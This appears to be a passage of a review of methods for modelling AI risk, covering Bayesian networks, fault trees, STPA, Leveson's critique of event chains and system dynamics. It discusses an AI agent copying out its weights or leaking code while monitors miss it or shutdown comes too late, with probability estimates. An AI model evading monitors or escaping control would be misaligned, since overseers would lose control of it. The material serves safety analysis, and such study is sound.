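A Bayesian network contains no feedback, even though information travels through it in both directions. In the version without the loop, an investigator who learns that the makers are improving the tool should raise the probability that many criminals use it from 0.5 to 0.9. This changes what the investigator believes, but it doesn't mean that improvement attracts criminals. The probability would rise by the same amount if improvement had no effect on them.

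Chains of failures fit acyclic models well as long as they never return to where they started. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Khakzad and colleagues, who used Bayesian networks to model how a small failure in one unit of an industrial plant can spread to others and become a major disaster.

### Why analysts keep their models acyclic

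*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a static Bayesian network with pieces of fault and event trees inside it, because the group wanted to estimate risk over one year from scarce data. (This is Steve Barrett of the research organisation SaferAI, not the Anthony Barrett of the superintelligence tree.) The group says attack trees, fault trees and event trees are transparent but "less good at handling feedback". Markov models, which follow a system as it jumps from state to state, can represent change over time, but they need many states and parameters that people rarely observe.

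Their basic formula for the misuse of AI is a product:

```
expected yearly damage = number of attackers
                         × attempts per attacker per year
                         × probability that an attempt succeeds
                         × damage per success
```

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of the steps the attacker has to complete, each conditional on the success of the steps before it. If there are several independent ways to succeed, the analyst combines their probabilities as in an OR gate.

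*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It takes the attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and first estimates the risk without AI. It then estimates how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty on a standard test of hacking ability. A computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges experts considered plausible, which gives a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

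A regulator can compare an estimate in dollars per year with a limit, as in aviation, where American rules require the worst failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Numerical predictions are also much easier to disprove than a prediction that risk will rise "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the records show no rise, Murray and colleagues would go back and check its assumptions. In the cyberattack report, Murray and colleagues advise against using their own figures for decisions yet, but add that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree.

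Jackson and colleagues care more about tracing an estimate back to its causes. They want to use Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model's contribution to cybercrime becomes intolerable. Anyone who disputed the answer could follow the arrows to the assumption responsible, or vary one input and see how much the result changed. A company could use the network this way to find which defence would reduce the risk most. Fault trees also have most of these advantages, but Jackson and colleagues consider them too static for AI systems whose risks keep changing.

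Experts can also check the steps one at a time. Murray and colleagues tested this with one of their reviewers, a cybersecurity expert who had twelve probabilities to check. They secretly falsified three, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, though it involved only one reviewer and one set of estimates. A reviewer checking this way could still miss a missing connection between two steps, because it doesn't appear among the estimates.

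### Feedback inside an expert's estimate

When attacks succeed more often, more criminals are likely to try them. The formula leaves out this feedback, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the probability of success. But they ask the experts who estimate the number of attackers to consider whether AI would entice less skilled ones, so some of the feedback can enter the model through those estimates.

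A made-up example shows how much can depend on this. Let 100 groups each make five attempts a year at an attack with three steps, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, so there are 50 successful attacks a year. Now suppose that AI makes each step a fifth more likely to succeed:

| | Groups | Chance of success | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
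| Without AI | 100 | 0.10 | 50 |
| With AI, same number of groups | 100 | 0.173 | 86 |
| With AI, groups increase in proportion to success | 173 | 0.173 | 149 |

An expert who foresees the extra groups can enter 173 in the model and get the third row right, but the model can still be wrong about the effect of a defence. Suppose better email filters bring the chance of success back down to 0.10. The model still has 173 groups, so it predicts 86 successful attacks. If the extra groups had come only because the attacks were working, many would leave again, and the number of successful attacks would drop towards 50. The model would then understate the value of the filters, because its number of groups doesn't depend on the chance of success.

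Experts also find it hard to agree on these numbers. Nine of them estimated one of the attack models for Murray and colleagues, and their answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the probabilities. The disagreement grew as they considered more capable AI. The probabilities varied less partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the numbers of attackers and attempts also depend on how people react to earlier attacks, and each expert has to imagine those reactions without writing them down.

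Language models used in place of experts gave probabilities close to the human estimates. Their estimates of quantities differed more from the human ones, and they often predicted a much smaller effect from AI.

Breaking an estimate into smaller parts would expose more of the reasoning behind it, but Murray and colleagues warn that this also has drawbacks. An expert who estimates whether a skilled attacker will get into a network can draw on everything they know about how such attempts turn out. If experts have to estimate each possible route separately, the analyst will miss some routes, and different experts may have different attacks in mind. A single broad estimate may therefore be more accurate than a detailed model of a poorly understood loop, although it is much harder to see what went into it.

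### Feedback left out

The nine cyberattack models are designed to leave out the loop from AI capability to revenue and back. Capability is an input, measured by a test score. Murray and colleagues estimated the risk with the best AI systems available at the time, and again with an AI that could reliably do every task in the tests. The first estimate was higher than the risk without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the second was significantly higher still. The models don't predict when an AI will reach the top score, so a user needs a separate forecast for that.

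This division of labour makes sense if capability affects risk but not the reverse. It works less well if harm also affects capability, for example if a wave of attacks leads governments to delay the next AI model. A user can rerun the calculation with a lower score, but must decide on that score separately.

The models also leave out much of the contest between attackers and defenders. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots, in which one likely attack meets one assumed set of defences. But defenders fix the weaknesses attackers have used, and attackers try something else, sometimes within hours. Murray and colleagues simplify their own model further by avoiding steps whose outcome would change the attacker's path.

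Leaving out feedback could make the estimate too high or too low. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker's first hundred failures inform the next attempt. A model that treats the attempts as independent will understate the chance that one eventually succeeds. If defenders learn faster than attackers, the same model will overstate it. An analyst who leaves out feedback therefore can't just add a safety margin, because it isn't clear which way the estimate is wrong.

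The one-year horizon is a good defence against some of these objections, because the loop through capability, revenue and computing power is slow enough that a model of the next twelve months will miss little of its growth. The loop between attackers and defenders is much faster. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By November, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A model built on the first case would have needed new probabilities, and perhaps new steps, before its year was up.

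Jackson and colleagues expect this and want analysts to review a network's structure regularly, as well as its numbers. Their sample threshold shows why. One way to cross it is for attackers' methods to change so that they outpace cyber defence. Whether this happens depends on how fast each side responds, but a static network can only hold the state of attack and defence at the last update. With frequent updates, someone could see a gap between attack and defence opening from one version to the next, but the network itself wouldn't predict it.

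These models also leave out harm that spreads gradually through society. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks whose effects cascade over time, such as labour market disruption.

### A loop does not supply a growth law

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, do draw loops, including one in which better AI makes AI research more productive, which leads to better AI. They immediately caution that "the existence of a feedback structure supplies no growth law by itself." AI might get better at tasks that aren't holding research back, or the extra research might run short of computing power or good ideas. They also distinguish three claims: that AI helps with research, that each improvement makes it help more, and that the process can sustain itself with little human direction. Evidence for the first doesn't establish the other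 two.

A feedback loop with a gain of 0.5 looks the same in a diagram as one with a gain of 1.1. Adding an arrow without estimating the loop's gain therefore makes the diagram more complete but doesn't show how much the risk changes.

This doesn't favour acyclic models, however. An arrow in a Bayesian network doesn't supply a probability either, so analysts ask experts for the probabilities. They could also ask experts to estimate a feedback loop's gain and delay. Those estimates might be poor, but so might an estimate of the number of attackers that rests on an unstated assumption about the same gain.

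Sienicki and Sienicki's formulas also leave out the feedback loop. They write the risk from an AI that acts on its own as a function of the weakness of the safeguards and the AI's properties, including its capability, autonomy and access. As in the cyberattack models, capability is an input, and the function doesn't model how the AI became so capable. They treat self-improvement as a possible "risk amplifier" that could make control harder to maintain, and note that it could also improve the tools for evaluation and defence. They don't give the function any numerical values.

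Sienicki and Sienicki use another loop to describe how a local failure might spread. A communications failure hinders an emergency response, repairs take longer, and the communications failure gets worse. In symbols, this is E1 → E2 → E3 → E1. They explain that the symbols stand for processes that affect one another over time, so the last arrow leads to a later stage of the communications failure and no event causes itself. They also insist that every arrow in a route to catastrophe needs its own argument. In this they work much like a fault tree analyst, checking each link separately and looking for one that a safeguard could break.

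### No agreement on a formalism

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop paper that standard Bayesian networks need extensions to represent feedback, which makes them less suitable for systems whose parts keep reacting to one another. Jackson and colleagues build Bayesian networks themselves. The group includes Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman, who also wrote the proposal for cyber risk thresholds, and Malcolm Murray, who worked on the SaferAI models.

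They think analysts could add feedback by giving nodes dates or by including a rule for how defenders respond, but they worry about the number of extra parameters. Even without loops, a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten has forty-five. Most current models assume the parameters are independent. This is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Every dated copy of a node would add more relationships to estimate, and the field has little data for the existing ones.

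Analysts could instead keep the model static and replace it often, but workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up. They could also use agent-based modelling, which simulates individual attackers and defenders as they react to one another. A third option is a method that starts from control and feedback, such as STPA, which Touzet and colleagues survey alongside fault trees.

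The workshop did not settle on a single formalism, but participants began to agree that the field would need several models. For instance, a model that helps a regulator judge whether a risk has crossed a limit may be a poor guide to which safeguard to buy. Jackson and colleagues also hope that comparing models with different assumptions will show which results to trust. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but rank the possible safeguards in the same order.

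Such a comparison can reveal an error only if the models don't all share the assumption that causes it. Two networks that both fix the number of attackers in advance could agree on an estimate of an email filter's value that is too low. Finding that error would require comparing them with a model in which attackers come and go.

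## Safety as control instead of a chain of events

Fault trees and Bayesian networks both describe a disaster as events that lead to other events. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, considers this too narrow for modern systems for several reasons, including feedback. She would start from control instead. In her view, somebody or something has to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident means this control was inadequate.

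Leveson (2011) recalls in *Engineering a Safer World* that she became very discouraged around 2000 because engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. Techniques such as fault trees had hardly changed, although almost every system engineers analyzed with them now contained digital components.

### Objections to event chains

Leveson (2004) had already made most of the case in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. She treats fault trees as event-chain models whose chains run backwards from the accident and may branch. She grants that such models work well for failures of physical parts in fairly simple systems.

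Leveson argues that the point at which an analyst stops tracing an accident backwards is arbitrary. Investigators who want someone to blame tend to stop when they find a suitable person. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, for instance, a maintenance worker left out a disk that should have been inserted into the pipes during washing. But Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had already eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce. A similar but less harmful leak had happened the year before. Leveson concludes that if the disk had been in place, something else would have triggered an accident.

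This applies to fault trees, because the analyst decides which events count as basic. In the weights tree, "intruder obtains an administrator's login" could rest on a dozen earlier events, from a careless employee to a cut in the training budget. But the objection isn't about loops, since a tree that goes back another ten years is still a tree. (A loop does make the problem worse, because a circle has no first event to stop at.)

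A chain of events can also leave out the conditions that link one event to the next. In 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to take the Rozo approach and then typed R into the flight computer. The computer used R for a different radio beacon, Romeo, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them. They include the pilots' hurry, the different codes that the chart and the computer used for the same beacon, the airline's failure to warn its crews about duplicate codes, and the lack of an international standard. Each is enough to explain the sequence, so an investigator can pick one and leave the other six problems uncorrected.

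A fault tree can include all seven, so the problem here lies more with the analyst than with the method's logic. Pressure to cut costs is harder to include, because it makes many failures more likely without being sufficient for any of them. Neither problem involves a feedback loop, and a Bayesian network can represent influences like cost pressure.

Some accidents happen even though no component fails. A computer at a chemical plant in England controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled it. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the cooling water had only begun to increase. The reactor overheated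 and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. Leveson complains that many fault trees contain a useless box labelled "Software Fails", which would not describe this accident because the software did what its programmers intended.

A fault tree can represent this accident, because "catalyst has just gone in AND an alarm freezes the controls" is an ordinary AND gate, whose inputs don't have to be failures. But an analyst who goes through the parts one by one, asking how each could break, will never think of that combination. This objection does partly concern loops, though balancing rather than reinforcing ones. The cooling water was there to counteract the heat, and the instruction to freeze the controls disabled that correction when it was most needed. A stuck valve had the same effect in the earlier heater tree, but here the controls froze by design.

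Leveson's remaining objection is that event models assume causes act in one direction, which makes feedback hard to include. *Safety-III*, her paper on healthcare, gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a treatment, sees how the patient responds, and chooses the next treatment accordingly. It also describes a harmful loop, in which a reward based on reported incidents changed what people reported. In some industries, government agencies and other payers tried to promote safety by rewarding the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. The groups reported fewer incidents, but serious accidents increased because people hid the minor incidents and nobody could learn from them.

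So a perfect method for handling loops would answer one of Leveson's objections and part of another. The nuclear engineers' techniques for breaking loops don't address the rest.

### STAMP and the controller's picture of the process

Leveson calls her alternative STAMP, for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its basic concept is the constraint, a condition that the system must always satisfy, such as a pressure that a reactor must never exceed. Control loops enforce the constraints:

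```
            controller
      (with a process model)
        |               ^
  control actions    feedback
        v               |
        controlled process
```

The controller can be a person, a program or a management team. The process model is the controller's picture of the current state of what it controls. For a person this is a set of beliefs, and for a program it may be a few stored variables. Feedback keeps the model up to date. If the feedback is wrong, missing or late, the controller may do something that would have been sensible in a different situation.

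Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, illustrates this with an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands in 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor with new catalyst and warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed ethylbenzene couldn't react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two did react, and gas built up. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots, and the operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat. Meanwhile an automatic system, working as designed, closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded.

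The operators turned a balancing loop into a reinforcing one by heating a reactor that was already too hot. Ju and colleagues assumed that inspection before start-up would almost always catch such a reversal. An inspector at Moerdijk could have confirmed that every valve worked and still missed the reversal, because it came from a false belief about the catalyst.

Control loops also sit on top of one another. At Moerdijk, the operators controlled the reactor, managers controlled the operators through training and work instructions, and Dutch regulators controlled the company through annual inspections. Each level had weaknesses. For example, the operators had written the start-up instructions themselves without the necessary experience, and the regulators mostly checked that the company had the right documents. Leveson calls this hierarchy the control structure and asks why each level didn't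 prevent the loss. She doesn't look for a root cause because she thinks root causes don't exist.

Leveson does not break completely with the older methods. Her account of Moerdijk begins with a numbered list of nine events, and she writes that the new approach extends the old assumptions about accidents rather than discarding them. In STAMP, a broken valve can still cause an accident, but it is one of several ways to lose control.

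### The four steps of STPA

STAMP is a theory of why accidents happen. To look for dangers in advance, engineers use a method built on it called STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, for which Leveson and John Thomas wrote the *STPA Handbook* (2018). It has four steps:

1. Identify the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances.
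2. Draw the control structure.
3. Go through every control action and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might act in that way, or why a safe action might have no effect.

In the third step of STPA, the analyst considers four ways each control action in the diagram can be unsafe: the controller doesn't take it, taking it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. These prompts, one of which is about timing, are narrower than the open question a person drawing a fault tree asks at each gate, which is what could cause this event.

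### A developer whose measurements arrive late

Suppose an AI developer has promised to match its safeguards to what its model can do. A safety committee sets the level of safeguards and must move to the next level when the model's score on a set of capability tests passes a threshold. The tests take two months, and the company keeps improving the model during that time, so the committee always sees a score for the model as it was two months earlier.

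The loss is serious harm to people outside the company. The hazard is a model in use with safeguards too weak for its capability. Turning the hazard round gives the constraint, which is that the safeguards must always be strong enough for the capability the model has today. The control structure looks like this:

```
        board and regulator
     |                       ^
policy, deadlines     quarterly reports
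     v                       |
         safety committee
     |                       ^
safeguard level       test score, two months old
     v                       |
  model in use, which the company keeps improving
```

The committee's main control action is to raise the safeguard level. All four prompts turn up something:

| Prompt | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The committee leaves the level alone although the model has passed the threshold |
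| Taken, with a hazard as the result | The committee replaces the old safeguards everywhere at once with new ones that turn out to work less well |
| Wrong time | The committee raises the level two months after the model passed the threshold |
| Wrong duration | The committee adds temporary safeguards during a test and lifts them before the result arrives |

The fourth step is to explain why the committee acts late. Its process model is always out of date, even when the testers and the committee do their jobs perfectly. The delay might grow in other scenarios. The board may reward on-time releases, so that testing loses staff, or the committee may have the right score but no authority to hold up a release.

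Leveson names three things people need to step in and prevent a loss: information that reveals the hazard, accurate information early enough to act on, and an effective action to take. The committee has the first and perhaps the third. The company could supply the second by requiring a test result before each change to the model goes into use. It could also apply the next level provisionally until the result arrives, or set the threshold low enough to leave room for two months of improvement.

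An analyst who drew a fault tree for the same company might well miss the problem. Someone looking for things that might go wrong has little reason to write down a delay that is part of the normal schedule. Even if the analyst included "measurement is late" as a basic event, it would drop out of the minimal cut sets, because it is always true here and the remaining events are sufficient without it.

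### STPA and loss of control over AI

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried the method on a scenario that Korbak and colleagues published earlier that year. In the scenario, an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing how far it can trust the agent, which might leak confidential code. Korbak and colleagues had sketched a safety case, a structured argument that this arrangement is safe enough. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, focused on one of each, and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes.

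One of the four unsafe actions is shutting the agent down too late. The team in charge of the safeguards detects an attempt to send out code, but keeps the agent running because of competitive pressure to finish important research. Mylius finds that this happens because business goals conflict with security rules, the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough, security staff lack the authority to insist, and decision-makers underestimate how damaging a leak would be. The other three involve a reset that doesn't fully work, a reviewer who wrongly approves the agent's output, and information that persists between tasks when it shouldn't.

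The weights tree doesn't account for a delayed shutdown. It assumes the model escapes only if it tries to copy itself out (C) and the monitor misses the attempt (D). In Mylius's scenario, the safeguards team notices, but the secret still gets out. The escape route should therefore be C AND (D OR the shutdown comes too late). If the team is too late in a tenth of the cases that the monitor catches, the probability of escape rises from 0.005 to 0.02 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.0065.

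So a fault tree can represent this finding once somebody has made it. A consequence that Mylius mentions in passing is harder to represent. Each override sets a precedent for the next, which would be a reinforcing loop. STPA adds little here either, since the precedent appears as a remark in a table, with no estimate of how much one override raises the chance of another.

Mylius shows that STPA can be applied to an AI company, but not that it works better than the alternatives. The analysis used a published scenario instead of a real company's systems, and nobody analysed the same scenario with a fault tree for comparison. Mylius claims only that STPA can find causes that an unstructured review might miss, and accepts that other systematic methods might find them too. The recommended next step is a pilot in which one or two people at an AI company analyse a single threat and track the cost.

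Mylius also connects STPA to the capability thresholds that AI companies already use. If an action becomes unsafe only once a model has a certain ability, the company needs a threshold at that point. Test results then update the controller's process model. In the safety committee example, this update arrives late.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, worked at a more general level. (This is Steve Barrett, not Anthony.) They went through the parts of the simplest relevant control loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI, and asked how the properties of AI could make each part inadequate. The result is a table of prompts for the fourth step of STPA.

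Many of these prompts concern what the controller believes about the AI. People may underestimate its capability, because new abilities have emerged or because it underperformed in tests, and rely on safeguards designed for a weaker system. They may also overestimate it and give it work it can't do. If it acts much faster than they can respond, they have to predict its behaviour and may do so badly. Other prompts concern institutions. An organisation may refuse to switch off a system it has come to depend on, and a government may relax its rules after a period without incidents that was only luck.

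Barrett and colleagues tested the framework on an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to detect bomb plots in chat messages. They found, for example, that the human overseers might withdraw a poorly performing agent too late, or put it back into service believing it was now safe. They report that the framework was easy to apply and that many rows of the table fitted. This is weak evidence of the framework's value, because the same people wrote the table and the test case. They did not compare the framework with other methods, and they say that no hazard analysis, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every hazard.

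Their study also excludes AI systems that recursively improve themselves, interactions between several AI agents, and the layers of management and regulation above the controller. These limits are reasonable for a first study, but they leave out both the feedback loop in which greater capability produces still more capability and the managers and regulators who might try to slow it down. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether the approach would work for a superintelligence. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible, trying to draw one might at least show the designers that they shouldn't build the system.

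### Hopkins's defence of the older models

Andrew Hopkins of the Australian National University thinks Leveson has exaggerated how much she differs from her rivals. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), he defends James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which depicts a system's safeguards as slices of cheese and their weaknesses as holes. An accident happens when the holes line up. Leveson wrote in her 2011 book that Reason merely reinvented an older model in which each cause sets off the next, like falling dominoes.

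Hopkins rejects this comparison, along with Leveson's claims that Reason's model assumes a single root cause, stresses human error, discounts systemic factors, and leaves out the possibility that the foundation for an accident was laid years earlier. Reason traced human errors back to the workplace and the organisation, and allowed for weaknesses that lie dormant for years. Hopkins accuses Leveson of attacking a straw man, the same charge Leveson makes against another safety theorist, Erik Hollnagel. Hopkins does not object to Leveson's own approach and finds it very similar to Reason's.

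The dispute is about what "cause" means. A falling domino is sufficient to knock over the next, but a hole in one slice of cheese doesn't make a hole in the next slice. Hopkins holds that each failed safeguard is necessary for the accident and none is sufficient alone. The same defence works for fault trees, which aren't rows of dominoes either. In the weights tree, the stolen login doesn't silence the alarm, but the theft requires both a stolen login and a silenced alarm, so the two events belong to one minimal cut set.

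However, Leveson doesn't always mean dominoes when she writes about chains. In her example of a linear chain in *Safety-III*, events A and B together lead to C, which leads to D. "A and B together" is an AND gate, but as in a row of dominoes, every arrow points towards the accident and none leads back. Fault trees have that property by definition. None of the five claims that Hopkins disputes is about feedback. Hopkins therefore weakens Leveson's complaints about stopping points and missing conditions, which a careful user of the older models can largely address, but not her complaint about one-way causes.

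### Risk without probabilities

STPA deliberately ends with a list of scenarios and no probabilities. Leveson defines risk by how effectively controls enforce the safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures, as is usual. She adds in *Safety-III* that the accuracy of calculated risk figures is controversial for complex systems that keep adapting. Software is a large part of her reason. Engineers can count how often pumps wear out, but a program with a flawed specification does the same wrong thing whenever the same situation arises. Mylius responds similarly to the criticism that STPA is subjective, arguing that expert judgement may be the most appropriate tool because data on the most advanced AI are sparse, the potential harm is severe, and numerical estimates can be unreliable when an event has no precedent.

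These are good reasons to distrust many of the numbers, but they don't remove the need to judge how likely a scenario is. The flaw in the English reactor's software was always there, but the accident could happen only if an alarm went off just after the catalyst was added. An engineer could have estimated how often that would happen. The power of a set of controls has no unit, so a regulator can't compare it with a limit such as one failure in a billion flight hours. It also doesn't help a company choose between two expensive safeguards that deal with different scenarios.

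Mylius suggests that companies concentrate on the hazards that worry them most, but someone who picks three hazards out of 18 is probably still weighing likelihood as well as severity, without writing either down. An analyst could instead use STPA to find the scenarios and then ask experts for probabilities, much as Murray and colleagues do for the steps of a cyberattack. Leveson's doubts about the numbers would still apply, but other people could at least see the numbers and dispute them.

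### How late is too late

A control diagram doesn't give the speed of a reinforcing loop, and the safety committee needs to know it. Suppose that the model's capability, on some numerical scale, doubles every D months, and that the tests report it L months late. The true capability is then 2^(L/D) times the latest score. Suppose also that the safeguards have some margin and remain adequate until the true capability is 1.5 times the score. The delay is safe as long as

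```
2^(L/D) ≤ 1.5,   which means   L ≤ 0.585 × D
```

If capability doubles every six months, the committee can tolerate a delay of about 3.5 months, so a two-month delay is acceptable. If it doubles every three months, the limit is about 1.75 months, and a two-month delay is too long. The control diagram and the table of unsafe control actions are the same in both cases. An analyst using STPA asks whether a measurement could arrive too late, but can't answer without knowing how fast the process moves.

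A reinforcing loop could shorten the doubling time from six months to three, for example if the company used each version of the model to help build the next. The committee's information would then get worse even though nobody had changed the control structure. The diagram represents that loop only by the words "which the company keeps improving" in the bottom box. An analyst could draw the loop explicitly, but would still have to estimate its gain and delay.

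Leveson warns in *Safety-III* that delays between cause and effect can make a system unstable. Whether a particular delay will do so depends on the numbers, and an engineer has to run the loop forward in time to find out. Jay Forrester's system dynamics, a way of simulating organisations that dates from the 1960s, is a tool for this that Leveson has long known. Her 2004 paper cites it as a precedent for modelling organisations in terms of control, and her 2011 book introduces it in a separate appendix.

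## Simulating growth with stocks, flows and loops

Growth modellers simulate a reinforcing loop to find out how fast it will run. They write down how each quantity affects the rate at which the others change, choose starting values, and have a computer calculate each week from the one before. Because each week depends only on earlier weeks, the loop doesn't make the calculation circular. The simulation produces a curve for each quantity, and an analyst can change one number, such as the time it takes to build a data centre, to see how the curves change.

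### Stocks, flows and delays

Forrester set out this approach, system dynamics, in a book of 1961, and John Sterman's textbook of 2000 explains the notation that many modellers use. They often begin with a causal loop diagram, in which every arrow has a sign. A plus means that a rise in the first quantity pushes the second up, and a minus means that it pushes the second down. A circle with an even number of minus signs (or none) is a reinforcing loop, and one with an odd number is a balancing loop:

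```
computing power -(+)-> capability -(+)-> revenue
                -(+)-> computing power                     reinforcing

computing power -(+)-> share of customers already served
                -(-)-> revenue from each extra unit
                -(+)-> computing power                     balancing
```

The diagram doesn't show which loop is stronger. To work that out, the modeller separates stocks from flows. Computing power is a stock. It changes only through two flows, the arrival of new machines and the wearing out of old ones, much as the water in a bath changes only through the tap and the drain.

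Suppose a company owns 100 units of computing power. Each year, a fifth of the units wear out, and every 100 units earn enough to buy 50 new ones, which arrive a year later. The stock gains 50 and loses 20, so it grows by 30% a year. If new units take three years to arrive instead of one, the signs in the diagram stay the same, but long-run growth falls to about 17% a year.

In the next case, delivery again takes one year, but the market fills up as the company grows. When the company owns K units, every 100 of them pay for only 50 × (1 − K/1000) new ones.

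| Units owned | New units | Units worn out | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 20 | +25 |
| 300 | 105 | 60 | +45 |
| 500 | 125 | 100 | +25 |
| 600 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The yearly gain rises until the company has about 300 units and then falls to zero. System dynamicists call this a shift in loop dominance. Both loops were there from the start, but the balancing loop became stronger as the stock grew. No event happened at 300 units that an analyst could enter in a fault tree.

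### How routine interruptions can cause a disaster

The same mechanism can make an organisation collapse. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) builds a model from published case studies, beginning with the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Both aircraft had landed there because a bomb attack had closed another airport. The KLM crew were close to their legal limit on working hours. The runways were narrow for a 747, cloud was drifting across the airfield, and messages from the control tower were garbled. A trained crew could have handled any one of these problems, but they accumulated, and the KLM captain began to take off without permission while the other aircraft was still on the runway.

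The stock in the model is the number of interruptions that the crew have not yet dealt with. (Rudolph and Repenning count an interruption by the number of mental steps it requires, so a hard one counts as several units.) New interruptions add to the stock and resolved ones leave it. The crew want to clear everything within a minute, and their normal pace is 10 units a minute, which gives

```
stress          = (units pending ÷ 1 minute) ÷ (10 units per minute)
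resolution rate = 10 units per minute × effect of stress
```

The effect of stress on work speed follows an upside-down U. Up to a point, people work faster under more pressure, so they clear the queue faster as it grows, which is a balancing loop. Beyond that point, they lose track of what is pending, make mistakes and have to redo work. A longer queue then slows them down, which makes the queue longer still, so the loop becomes a reinforcing one.

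Rudolph and Repenning tested the model by raising the arrival rate, which averaged 10 interruptions a minute, for a single minute. When they doubled it, the queue grew, the simulated crew sped up, and conditions returned to normal within minutes. When they raised it by 120%, adding about two more interruptions than doubling did, the crew sped up briefly and then slowed down. About seven minutes into the run, the crew was resolving interruptions more slowly than new ones arrived, and the queue then grew without limit.

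The reason is a tipping point. The upside-down U crosses the arrival rate at two levels of stress. At the lower level, the crew keep up and small disturbances fade. At the upper level, they also just keep up, but any extra interruption starts the vicious circle. A disturbance that pushes stress past the upper level therefore causes a collapse even if arrivals immediately return to normal. The model's rights and the monitor behaved the same way earlier, when a one-day mistake had a permanent effect.

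Average workload is a poor guide to this danger. In two runs that both averaged 10 arrivals a minute, the one with twice as much variation survived for more than fifty minutes and then collapsed within a few. Rudolph and Repenning also ran the model 1,000 times at each of twelve levels of variation. Even at the lowest level, some simulated crews lasted only 78 minutes and others 15,000. A heavier average workload brings the two crossing points closer together, until the slightest disturbance is enough to cause a collapse.

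The model suggests that the number of events at Tenerife and how quickly they came mattered more than which events they were, and that a different dozen would have had the same effect. An analyst could draw a fault tree with the cloud, the radio and the working hours under an AND gate, but covering the other combinations would make the list of minimal cut sets enormous, and each set would need a note about how busy the crew already was.

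The evidence for the upside-down U is mixed. The idea began with experiments in which psychologists gave electric shocks to mice in a maze, and critics doubt that it applies as widely as people have used it. Rudolph and Repenning reply that studies of tasks under severe time pressure tend to support it. Their main conclusion, that a tipping point exists, requires only that unresolved interruptions accumulate and that a large enough pile of them slows people down. The location of the tipping point does depend on the full curve, which nobody measured for the KLM crew, so the contrast between 100% and 120% illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate for any real cockpit. A team that reviews alerts from AI agents could also have a tipping point if unread alerts pile up and hurried reviewers make mistakes that cause more alerts.

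Other researchers have applied system dynamics to industrial safety. *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster* (Cooke, 2002) models the causes of a fatal 1992 explosion at a Canadian coal mine. *A Conceptual Model of Operational Risk* (Cooke and Rohleder, 2005) concludes from that model that the same production system can run safely or head for disaster, depending on the parameters. *The Application of System Dynamics Modelling to System Safety Improvement* (Shire, Jun and Robinson) reviews forty studies.

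### The growth equation for AI research

Models of AI growth usually have a stock too, the efficiency of AI software, which they call A. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed for innovation in general in 1995. In a common notation,

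```
dA/dt = A^φ · L^λ
```

The left side is the flow, the speed at which researchers improve the software. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is negative, each improvement is harder than the last because the easy ideas have gone. If φ is between 0 and 1, past progress helps, but A's percentage growth still slows if the number of researchers is fixed.

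To close the loop, suppose AI does all the research. A fixed stock of computers can then run twice as many AI researchers whenever the software becomes twice as efficient, so L is proportional to A. Leaving out the constant,

```
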